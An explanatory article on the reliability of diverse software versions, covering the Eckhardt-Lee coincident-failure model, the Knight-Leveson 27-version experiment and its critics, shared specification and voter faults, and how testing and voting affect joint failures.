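E[θ²] is an average over all the pairs of programs that two teams might write, but an operator installs only one pair. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with five inputs and four possible programs, two of which fail on exactly the same inputs. Call those two type L and the others K and M. A team writes K with probability 0.1, a program of type L with probability 0.6, and M with probability 0.3. Their failure probabilities are 0.0055, 0.0085 and 0.0005. Two isolated teams can then produce the following pairs:

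| Pair | Chance of getting this pair | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two of type L | 0.36 | 0.0085 |
| K and L | 0.12 | 0.0045 |
| Two copies of K | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| Two copies of M | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| M with K or L | 0.42 | 0 |

The probability that both versions in a pair fail together averages 0.0037 over all pairs, about 110 times what independence predicts from the average version's failure probability of 0.0058. Yet 42 per cent of projects would end with two versions that never fail together, and another 36 per cent would end with a pair that fails together more often than an average single version fails. Eckhardt and Lee anticipated the objection that some pairs never fail together. They replied that such a pair does not refute a theorem about averages, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased.

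*Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 1998) considers a specific pair of programs rather than the average pair. For two finished programs, only the inputs that make both fail matter. Nobody can list those inputs, but testers can measure how often each version fails on different classes of input. Even if the versions fail independently within every class, multiplying their overall failure rates is an unsafe way to estimate how often both fail if some classes are harder than others.

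*Estimating Bounds on the Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2003) uses each version's failure rates on different classes of input to put upper and lower bounds on the reliability of a pair. Suppose that 10 per cent of a reactor system's inputs arise during start-up. One version fails on 1 per cent of start-up inputs and 0.01 per cent of the others, and the second fails on 0.5 per cent and 0.05 per cent. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives about one joint failure per million inputs. Multiplying the rates within each class and then taking the weighted average gives about five per million. Littlewood and colleagues advise regulators not to accept a claimed joint failure rate below the figure calculated class by class, because difficulty probably varies within each class too.

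Two versions cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. This gives an upper bound on joint failures of 950 per million using the overall rates, and 590 using the rates for each class, because a different version is better in each class. The classes narrow the range, but it still runs from 5 to 590 per million.

### Estimating difficulty

Measuring θ(x) for a single input requires many separately developed programs for the same task. An experiment can supply them, but a company that builds two versions of a control program has too few. Littlewood and colleagues therefore consider the variance term impossible to estimate for a new development.

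One way around the problem is to estimate something simpler, the probability of the most likely fault. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) starts from a list of potential faults, each of which affects a fixed set of inputs and has some probability of being in a version. If the faults occur independently of one another and of the faults in the other version, the average probability that a pair fails together is at most the failure probability of one version multiplied by the probability of the most likely fault. In the first example, a single fault with probability 0.1 affects 1 per cent of inputs, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, the same value calculated from θ. An assessor still has to judge the probability of the most likely fault, and the bound fails if something makes both teams introduce the same fault.

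Engineers can calculate a different kind of bound when they know one of the two difficulty functions. The Eckhardt-Lee argument also applies to hardware, whose chance of failure can depend on what a demand requires it to do. In *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) studied a nuclear protection system with software in one channel and only hardware in the other. They could sort the demands on the system into fewer than 20 types and estimate how often the hardware failed on each, but they had only an overall failure probability for the software.

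Their worst case assigns as many of the software's failures as possible to the type of demand on which the hardware fails most often, then to the next worst type, and so on. Suppose the hardware fails on 1 per cent of demands of one type, which makes up 5 per cent of all demands, and on 0.01 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the software fails once in a thousand demands overall. If the failures were independent, both would fail together about 0.6 times per million demands. In the worst case, all the software's failures occur on the first type of demand, and both fail together 10 times per million.

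If the hardware were equally reliable on every type of demand, the two channels would fail independently however the software's failures were distributed. Littlewood and Miller had already proved the general result that constant difficulty in one channel is enough for independence. Both results require the channels to fail independently within each type of demand. If difficulty also varies among demands of the same type, the true chance of joint failure can exceed the calculated worst case.

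## The Knight-Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Eckhardt and Lee's examples use invented difficulty functions. Finding out how real programs behave requires many versions of one program and enough inputs to catch rare failures. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, gathered both in 1984. They published the full results as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986).

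Earlier experiments had not settled whether program versions fail together more often than chance would predict. In two of them, the researchers ran two versions and accepted any output on which both agreed, so they could not have noticed when both gave the same wrong answer. John Kelly and Avižienis had found 21 related faults in a set of programs at UCLA, but they had not set out to answer this question.

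### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degree courses, and two had more than five years.

The task came from an aerospace company. The program decides whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. It receives up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using rules supplied with the input. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values: the launch decision, a list of 15 intermediate results and a 15-by-15 table of 225 more.

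A flaw in the specification could have misled every student. The Research Triangle Institute had already used the problem in a three-version study and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove them. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another but let them consult any reference book. The students asked questions and received answers by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, every student received the answer.

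Each student had 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of every version.

All 27 versions then processed the same million random inputs. A 28th program, the gold program, supplied the correct answers. It came from the Research Triangle Institute's study, where it had already run on several million inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's or if it stopped with an error. This comparison could not detect a fault shared by all 28 programs, but such a fault could only have made the count of coincident failures too low.

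Most radar scans look much like the one before, so Knight and Leveson treated each of the million test inputs as an unusual event, such as a new object entering the field of view. At one unusual event every ten minutes, the tests represent about 20 years of operation.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 (including those six) were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, and the worst, version 22, was right on 99.0 per cent. The students had estimated the reliability of their own programs at between 0.75 and 1, and most of the programs exceeded those estimates.

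### The test of independence

Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the shares of the million inputs on which each version failed. If the versions fail independently, then for any one input

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

P(exactly one fails) = P(no version fails) × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

and the probability that two or more fail is whatever remains when both are subtracted from 1. The published counts add up to 18,962 failures, or about 700 per version. Putting them into these formulas gives the middle column of the table.

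| Versions that failed on an input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | 0.5 | 704 |

Knight and Leveson combined the last two rows for their test. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs; if failures were independent, about 127 would be expected. The standard deviation for that expected count is about 11, so the excess is about 100 standard deviations. Knight and Leveson report a z value of 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count nearer 126. The threshold for rejecting independence at the 99 per cent confidence level was 2.33.

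Unlike z, Bishop's dependency factor does not grow with the number of tests, and its value here is about 10. The departure from independence is much greater for larger groups of versions. If versions failed independently, a million inputs would probably not include any on which three or more failed, but there were 704, including two on which eight versions failed. Still, about four failures in five happened on inputs that every other version handled correctly.

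One might suspect that students who had taken the same courses were making the same mistakes. But all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved both universities. They also published the number of shared failures for every pair made up of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. Here are six of those pairs, with the number that independence predicts from each version's own failure count:

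| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 0.03 | 71 |
| 3 (2,297) | 20 (936) | 2.2 | 325 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 22 | 52 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 11 | 15 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0.6 | 0 |

Version 20 failed on every input on which version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8. Versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs on which version 7 failed. Versions 6 and 22 were among the least reliable of the 27, but they failed together hardly more often than expected by chance. The pairs vary as widely as the theory of input difficulty allows, and nobody could have predicted from the way the students worked which versions would back each other up well.

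### The same mistake and the same input

The statistical test uses only the programs' outputs. When Knight and Leveson looked for the causes, they found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs.

The faults confined to one program were often simple mistakes. One student forgot to assign a value to a function on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory, and the program failed 607 times. Another typed y[i] where y[j] belonged and caused 1,297 failures. Most of the shared faults were more obscure. Knight and Leveson describe two of them.

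The specification requires programs to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by computing the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are on a line, the angle is 180 degrees when the chosen point lies between the others and zero when it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, because it interacted differently with the rest of each program. The first version also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

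The other shared fault arose because four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, since different angles between 0 and 180 degrees have different cosines. But computers round numbers, and the experiment's comparison function deliberately ignored very small differences. The cosine hardly changes near zero, so a program that compares cosines can treat two different small angles as equal. For example, the cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 degrees agree to four decimal places.

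Four programmers made this same mistake, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions but made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. Counting shared mistakes in the code would therefore exaggerate how often the versions fail together, and a voter would have masked most of these failures. Even so, eight is far more than chance predicts. If the four versions had failed independently, each on at most 206 of a million inputs, the expected number of inputs on which more than one failed would be at most about 0.25.

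*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their faults and found equivalent logical errors in some cases and, in others, apparently different errors that caused statistically correlated failures. Knight and Leveson write that these correlations puzzled them at first because some of the faults were in totally unrelated parts of the programs. They came to see that the function a program computes along an input's path mattered more than any single faulty statement on that path.

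To take an invented example, suppose three radar echoes lie exactly on a line. One program fails because its author forgot a case in the straight-line condition. Another has a correct straight-line condition but fails when it looks for a circle through the three points, because its formula divides by the area of their triangle, which is zero. The two mistakes are unrelated, but the same unusual input exposes both. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, and that minor changes to the way programmers work would do little to reduce correlated failures.

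Paul Ammann and Knight mapped some of the inputs on which these programs fail (Knight, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, 1987). They varied two coordinates of an input, held the others fixed and marked where the program gave a wrong answer. For two faults in version 6, the wrong answers formed patches with no correct answers inside, at the resolution they used. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight placed the grid points 0.2 apart for one fault and 0.000001 apart for the other. Shifting every radar echo by a tiny distance could move an input out of such a patch, though how often this worked depended heavily on the fault.

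Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for the large share of common faults, which could both be true. The first is that some parts of the problem may be harder, and the students did name surprisingly similar parts when asked in a questionnaire what had given them the most trouble. The second is that people may make many individual slips, but compilers and testing catch those more readily than misunderstandings that many people share. Knight and Leveson thought flaws in the specification were an unlikely cause, since it had been used in an earlier experiment and the common faults they found were not caused by any ambiguity in it.

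### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson concluded in their journal article that the assumption of independence behind some analyses of N-version programming does not hold for the particular problem they studied. They said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs.

Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's versions lowered the average failure rate, and they did not conclude that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. They argued that the improvement may be smaller than a calculation based on independence predicts. They suggested that a system might reach the required reliability with more versions, if its designers used Eckhardt and Lee's model to choose the number. They also recommended research into common faults, so that software designers could look for shared weaknesses and design them out, as hardware designers do, instead of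 relying on chance to make programs different.

Knight and Leveson's advice about safety-critical systems is easy to misquote because it exists in two forms. A manuscript of the paper recommends deferring the use of N-version programming in crucial systems until there is more evidence. The journal version recommends this only "if the reliability analysis of the system has been performed assuming independence of failures." Some readers went well beyond both forms. A lecturer at the University of Washington wrote on a 1997 slide for a computer science course of being "still completely opposed to this approach" because of the experiment.

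### The objections and the replies

Nearly all the published criticism came from Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. By 1990 Knight and Leveson were tired of it and published a reply that quotes the criticisms and answers them one at a time.

The most sweeping complaint was that the students had not used N-version programming at all. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a rigorous process, not just the separate writing of several programs. A coordinating team prepares the specification and handles all communication, and the programming teams send it every question in a standard written form. The coordinators keep the messages so that, if two versions share a fault, they can search for the "fault leak" through which it might have spread, such as a casual conversation or a faulty manual. Because Knight and Leveson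 had documented no such rules, Avižienis held that their figures measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers".

Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definition Avižienis published in 1977, which calls for equivalent programs to be generated independently from one specification. They had also controlled communication much as he had, through written questions and broadcast answers, and some of their programmers were strangers who lived 3,000 miles apart. The faults support their reply, because people come to believe on their own that comparing cosines is as good as comparing angles, and stricter isolation would not have prevented that.

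Avižienis also wrote that his group had refined the process through five studies since 1975 and now considered it complete enough for quantitative predictions. He thought the numbers from any one study before that point reflected the process, specification and programmers of the time. This is a fair reason not to generalise from the 1986 figures, but it applies equally to the earlier UCLA studies, which therefore could not show that versions written by the proper method fail independently.

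The critics also objected to the choice of programmers and the size of the task. The 27 students worked alone on a class project, whereas programmers in a later UCLA study worked in teams of two and were paid a salary for 12 weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson saw no reason why pay or the season would make programmers less likely to make the same mistakes. They agreed that professionals might produce different results, but not necessarily better ones, since students' errors may well be more random. Faults in the program of one Irvine programmer, who had more than ten years of professional experience, caused failures that correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student who had none.

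The launch interceptor specification ran to six pages and the UCLA one, for an aircraft's automatic landing system, to 64. Avižienis and Lyu argued that a small problem leaves less room for different solutions. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because they had removed everything about how to solve the problem, while the UCLA document prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. The UCLA researchers had reported that part of their specification was too detailed and limited diversity. Both tasks were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA Pascal program had 1,288 lines and the launch interceptor programs averaged 554, while a medium-sized commercial program had at least 50,000. Neither study could provide much evidence about faults in the connections between the parts of a large system.

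Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were unsuitable for such software, but explained that the acceptance test only checked that a program was fit for the experiment, after its author had already tested it. The versions in their experiment failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, compared with 27 per cent for 18 programs from an earlier study by Kelly, although Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly might have picked difficult inputs.

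More testing also seems unlikely to have removed the shared faults. In a study of eight versions, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers. Figures from the UCLA landing study support this, though the numbers are very small. Its researchers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only two of them were identical to each other. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, again including one identical pair, which is a much larger share.

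Another objection concerned the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted an N-version system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, while Joseph wanted to count only cases in which the versions agreed on a wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a programmer could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. The appropriate definition depends on the application, but the choice does not affect the test of independence, which depends only on whether versions fail on the same input. A student at Virginia later repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 values and got identical results.

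Finally, the critics said that their own experiments had produced different results. Avižienis and Lyu reported that simultaneous similar errors were rare in the landing study, and they cited the small number of identical faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the published study included no failure rates and no test of independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, as the cosine fault shows.

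A NASA-led study with four universities did run the test. It produced 20 versions of another program, using a method close to UCLA's in the landing study, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. Dave Eckhardt's group, which included Kelly, also rejected independence. This result is better evidence than either side's arguments about method because it came from a different task and a more controlled process, and one of the critics took part.

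Avižienis had also objected to the word "experiment" because it implies a repeatable procedure. Knight and Leveson had published both the procedure and the specification. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) describes how other researchers repeated the experiment 40 years later, with language models writing the programs.

### Later data from one of the critics

Lyu later collected data that look more favourable to N-version programming. In Hong Kong in 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates each wrote a program for the NASA study's task of estimating a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be faulty. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that 30 of the versions had no failures in 100,000 random tests. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. On 57 inputs,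 two of the four failed together, and Cai and colleagues take this low number as support for the method.

If the versions failed independently, the four failure counts would imply about 62 such inputs, so the test that Knight and Leveson used would not reject independence here. But the pairs differed widely. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, about three times as often as chance predicts, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, although chance predicts 17 joint failures. The versions were not independent, but in this set the extra joint failures in some pairs were offset by the missing ones in others.

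Unlike the students in 1984, the Hong Kong teams also had a specification that earlier users had already corrected, and every version had to pass the same acceptance test of about 1,200 inputs. That test exposed many shared faults, including an error in setting the display mode in 13 of the 34 versions, and the teams removed them before the final count. Knight and Leveson had given each program its own acceptance test to avoid this filtering. The 57 coincident failures therefore reflect only the faults that remained after a common test, and do not show that the 34 teams had originally made different mistakes.

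## What all the versions share: specification, comparison rule and tests

The 34 Hong Kong teams worked separately, but they all used the same specification, and their programs all went through the same acceptance test. When versions like theirs run together, the system also uses a single rule to decide whether their outputs agree. A mistake in the specification, the rule or the test can affect every version, however carefully the project isolates its programmers.

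### Errors in the specification

If a specification gives the wrong formula, all the versions that implement it correctly will produce the same wrong output, and the voter will accept it. Tests will not expose the mistake if the testers take the expected outputs from the same specification.

Specification faults also survive testing better than coding mistakes do. Bishop cites an experiment at KFK, the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, with three versions of a reactor shutdown program. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults. In ten cases two of the three versions had the same fault, which is enough to outvote a correct third version.

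In the Project on Diverse Software, researchers compared the finished programs from England, Norway and Finland and found that every fault came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, not from a design error. The teams had often filled the gaps differently, so five of the faults appeared in only one program and two appeared in two programs. Separate teams therefore give some protection against a vague specification, but little against one that is clear and wrong, unless a team notices the error and asks about it.

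Careful management can remove many of these faults. In the UCLA landing study, only two of the 93 faults were shared specification faults, caused by illegible text and a failure to act on a specification change. Bishop reports that in a later flight-control experiment, which used an improved process, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The process relies on coordinators who send corrections to every team, so a wrong correction would also reach every team. The Shape of Code notes that language models wrote versions of the launch interceptor program from Knight and Leveson's specification. Those versions would inherit any error left in it. Separately written blockchain clients, the programs that maintain a blockchain's records, can similarly share a wrong configuration setting.

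### Writing several specifications

Kelly and Avizienis had programmers write 18 programs from three different specifications, one in English, one in the formal specification language OBJ and one in PDL, a language for describing program designs. They still found 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three specifications, which made them independent only in syntax. If that person misunderstood the task, all three could contain the same mistake.

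Voting among three of these programs reduced the failure rate on 100 test inputs only from 27 to 20 per cent. Related faults explain only part of this poor result, because even three independent versions that each fail 27 per cent of the time would produce a wrong majority about 18 per cent of the time.

If different people write separate specifications, they might avoid repeating one person's misunderstanding, but the specifications may then describe different systems. Suppose one specification requires an alarm above 80 degrees and another requires it at 80 degrees or above. At exactly 80 degrees, programs that follow their own specifications will disagree, and the vote will depend on how many teams received each specification.

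Someone therefore has to check that the specifications are equivalent. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that used two independent specifications in a formal language and checked their consistency mathematically before development continued. Such a check exposes a mistake in one specification but not the same mistake in both. Bishop concludes that most projects would in practice use one good specification unless they could prove that several were equivalent. In the experiments he reviews, relatively formal notations reduced omissions and ambiguities.

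### Logic that hides errors

Even a correct specification can make versions fail together, because it prescribes the same logic for all of them. In early versions of the programs from the Project on Diverse Software, researchers found pairs of apparently unrelated faults that caused coincident failures unusually often. These faults affected an output that was 1 if at least one of several conditions was 1. If a program wrongly computes one condition as 1, the mistake changes the output only when the correct output is 0, because otherwise the output is 1 anyway. Faults in different conditions can therefore cause failures only in those same cases, which makes the failures more likely to coincide.

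Suppose the correct output is 0 on 5 per cent of inputs. Two versions each wrongly set a condition to 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of each other and of the correct output. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.000005, which is 20 times the probability if the failures were independent. The ratio is 1/P₀, where P₀ is the probability that the correct output is 0, and does not depend on how often the versions set the condition wrongly.

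The launch interceptor specification contains many operations of this kind. Bishop's analysis indicates that they could make coincident failures ten or even a hundred times more frequent than independence predicts, so the task may be close to a worst case. Error masking could therefore account for some of the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson measured. Masking cannot be the only cause of dependence, because the versions in the NASA-led study still failed together on a task with little masking. Two different faults in that study affected the detection of broken sensors, and their failures coincided because both tended to occur when a sensor's status changed.

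### When correct versions disagree

An N-version system can fail even if none of its versions contains a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) identified the cause in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so versions that calculate the same quantity in different ways can get slightly different results. The difference may be harmless until each version compares its result with a threshold to decide what to do next.

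Suppose a specification says to open a relief valve fully if the pressure is at least 100. At lower pressures, the program calculates the flow and opens the valve 60 per cent if the flow is at least 20, and 30 per cent otherwise. Three correct versions receive an input for which both quantities are almost exactly at their thresholds:

| Version | Computed pressure | Computed flow | Valve opening |
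|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.00001 | Not needed | 100% |
| B | 99.99999 | 20.00001 | 60% |
| C | 99.99998 | 19.99999 | 30% |

Any of these openings may be acceptable so close to the thresholds, but the voter receives three different answers, with no majority. A single program would have opened the valve. With only one threshold, at least two of the three versions would have agreed.

A tolerance does not solve the problem, because it only moves the threshold. If the versions treat any pressure within 0.001 of 100 as equal to 100, all three now open the valve fully, but computed pressures of 99.99899 and 99.99901 fall on opposite sides of the new threshold, 99.999. Rounding to two decimal places fails in the same way, since 99.9949 becomes 99.99 and 99.9951 becomes 100.00.

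Brilliant and colleagues proved that no rule can solve the problem if each version applies it without communicating with the others. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives their theorem, which concerns rules that convert nearby numbers to one common value. For example, a rule that gives the whole numbers 1 and 2 the same value, and also 2 and 3, and so on, gives every whole number the same value, which makes comparison useless.

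The versions can agree on a number at a cross-check point before they compare it with the threshold. Every version must then calculate that number, which limits how differently the teams can design their programs. Knight and Leveson quote the UCLA researchers' remark that checks on intermediate results had restricted how programmers could combine operations.

The harm a disagreement does depends on what the program stores. If it uses only the latest inputs, the disagreement normally ends when the inputs move away from the threshold. Two versions of an aircraft program that chooses its flight mode by height may be in different modes for a while, but further height readings should bring them back together. A program that permanently ignores any sensor it classifies as broken is more dangerous. If one version rejects a sensor and another keeps using it, they may disagree indefinitely, and the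 system may have to switch to a backup.

Brilliant and colleagues also proposed that each version signal to the voter when a comparison is too close to trust. The voter then ignores that version's output, so the system has less protection, or none, until the uncertainty ends.

Some applications avoid most of the difficulty of comparing outputs. Bishop notes that when conditions are exactly on the borderline, a reactor protection system can safely either shut down or wait, so a disagreement causes only a short delay. Railway signals are either on or off, which removes the rounding problem, but several decisions may still be equally correct. If three versions each let a different train through a junction, a separate majority vote on each train would stop all three. The voter must therefore choose a consistent set of outputs.

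Nobody has a general way to estimate how often inconsistent comparisons will occur, but they have occurred in several N-version experiments. Small numerical differences made versions in the Research Triangle Institute's study appear to fail. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all 27 students the same comparison function, but that function contributed to the failures of the programs that used it to compare cosines.

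### The voter

A voter that compares numerical outputs also needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too narrow, the voter rejects correct outputs that differ slightly, and if it is too wide, the voter may accept wrong outputs that happen to be close together. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) point out that two outputs can each match a third without matching each other, a problem that grows with the number of versions. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, an output of 1.04 matches both 1.00 and 1.08, which differ from each other by 0.08. The designer has to decide whether this counts as a majority.

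Agreement between versions is also weaker evidence of correctness when there are few possible outputs, because wrong answers are then more likely to match. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) therefore models agreement and correctness separately.

A single voter is a single point of failure because every output passes through it. Engineers can use three voters, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did with their circuits, but three copies of a voting program contain the same faults and use the same tolerance. Separately written voters would still share a specification.

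### Testing with the same inputs

Testing makes each version more reliable, but it can also make the remaining failures more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, extend the Eckhardt-Lee model to include this effect. They treat the test suite, the set of inputs that testers try, as a random choice, like the program itself. They assume that testers recognise every failure the suite triggers and that programmers repair the faults perfectly.

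Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn program still fails on input x after testing with suite t. Let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the suites that testers might choose, which makes it the difficulty function for tested programs. If two versions undergo testing with separate, independently chosen suites, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they undergo testing with the same suite,

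P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen suite. The variance is zero only if every suite is equally effective at preventing failures on x. Averaged over all inputs, the probability becomes

P(both fail) = (E[ζ])² + Var(ζ) + E[Var(ξ(X, T))].

Here X is a random input, and the variance in the last term is over the choice of suite. The first two terms have the same form as in the Eckhardt-Lee model, and the last is the increase in the probability that both versions fail from testing them with the same suite.

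In the earlier task, a tenth of programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs. Suppose one fault causes all these failures and each test suite has an even chance of exposing it.

| Testing | Chance that one version fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Same suite for both versions | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| A separate suite for each version | 0.0005 | 0.000025 |
| Both suites on both versions | 0.00025 | 0.000025 |

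With the same number of tests per version, separate suites leave half as many joint failures as a shared suite. If two versions contain the same fault, a shared suite that misses it in one misses it in both, whereas separate suites give two chances to catch it in at least one. Acceptance tests commonly use one suite for all versions, so Popov and Littlewood warn against applying the original Eckhardt-Lee formula to versions that have passed such a test.

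Despite their result, a project may still have reason to share its test suites. If tests take a lot of effort to write but little to run, it can run both suites on both versions. In the example, this leaves the chance of joint failure at 0.000025 and halves each version's own failure rate. If the two versions failed because of different faults, the extra tests would also reduce joint failures. With forced diversity, the additional term is a covariance, which could be negative. A shared suite would then give the more reliable pair, but Popov and Littlewood do not know what conditions would make the covariance negative.

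### Testing versions against each other

Testers often lack a trusted program that supplies the correct outputs, so in back-to-back testing they run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement. This makes large numbers of tests easy to run, but it misses errors when all the versions give the same wrong answer.

Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of 10,000 equally likely inputs, and on ten of those inputs both give the same wrong output. Testers compare the outputs on all 10,000 inputs, and programmers repair every failure that shows up as a disagreement, so only the ten shared failures remain. Each version now fails a tenth as often, but the chance that both fail together has not changed. Before testing, the second version was right on 90 per cent of the inputs where the first failed, but now it is wrong on all of them, so the pair is no more reliable than either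 version alone.

In Popov and Littlewood's worst case for back-to-back testing, coincident failures always produce identical outputs. In their best case, the outputs always differ, so the testers detect every failure and back-to-back testing works as well as a shared test suite with a perfect source of correct answers.

Susan Brilliant and Knight found that faults in the launch interceptor programs usually overlapped only partly. One version's straight-line fault caused 231 failures, including all 37 failures that a similar fault caused in another version. If these were the only faults, the two versions would disagree on at least 194 inputs. After programmers repaired the first version, comparing the two again would also reveal the other's 37 failures. Back-to-back testing can therefore expose a shared fault if the fault causes additional failures in one version.

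Agreement between versions becomes weaker evidence that they are correct as this testing continues. Brilliant and Knight criticise a reliability analysis by Saglietti and Ehrenberger because it assumes that identical failures are less likely than disagreements. This assumption is plausible before testing, but exhaustive comparison removes all the disagreements and can leave identical failures.

In experiments, back-to-back testing has found about as many faults as other methods. According to Bishop, it found 18 of 27 faults in launch interceptor programs, the same number as more laborious methods. In a repeat of the Project on Diverse Software, it found 31 of 33. The testers in that repeat investigated every disagreement, whereas the launch interceptor testers counted a fault as found only if a majority vote correctly identified the faulty version.

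The repeat also compared newly corrected programs with the project's original final programs, which the researchers had considered perfect. This revealed a fault that the original programs shared because an acceptance test was incorrect. Popov and Littlewood suggest modelling wrong instructions given to all teams as a common test that introduces failures instead of removing them.

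## How much voting helps when failures are correlated

Versions that share a specification, an acceptance test and a set of hard inputs are unlikely to fail independently. A second or third version may still be worth paying for, because a voter can mask most failures. Researchers measure the gain from voting by dividing the average failure rate of a single version by that of a three-version voting system.

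### The NASA experiment

The NASA-led study that rejected independence also provides data on how much voting helps. In 1985, pairs of graduate students at North Carolina State University, UCLA and the universities of Illinois and Virginia spent ten weeks writing the study's 20 Pascal programs. Each program calculates acceleration from eight sensors and has to detect when a sensor fails and stop using it. Each version went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests before the final run of 920,746 inputs. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) used the results to compare voting systems with single versions in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

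The versions varied widely in reliability. According to the failure counts in Walker and Caglayan (1991), *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, seven of the 20 versions never failed and three failed only once each. One UCLA version failed on about 5.8 per cent of inputs and one Illinois version on about 4.6 per cent, and these two produced about 97 per cent of all the failures.

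The counts also determine how often a majority would have failed, averaged over the 1,140 trios that 20 versions can form. The table compares the result with the same calculation for two other experiments. The figures for Knight and Leveson's versions come from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000), and those for the Hong Kong programs follow from the failures that Cai and colleagues recorded. The last column shows how often a majority would fail if each version kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others.

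| Experiment | One version fails | Vote of three fails | Gain | Gain if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.000037 | 19 | about 640 |
| NASA, 20 versions | 0.0053 | 0.00041 | 13 | about 115 |
| Hong Kong, 34 versions | 0.0014 | 0.000003 | about 460 | about 410 |

In the two American experiments, voting made failure more than ten times rarer, but if the versions had failed independently, the gain would have been about 9 times larger in one experiment and 34 times larger in the other. In the Hong Kong experiment, the gain was close to what independent failures would give, though a common acceptance test had already removed many shared faults from those programs.

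Cai and colleagues report a gain of about 15,000, which is 32 times too high. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible trios, but every pair that fails together belongs to 32 trios. They also fitted a model that bounds joint failure, and it gave gains of 80 to 330 for the NASA programs. Even the lower figure is six times the gain calculated from the failure counts.

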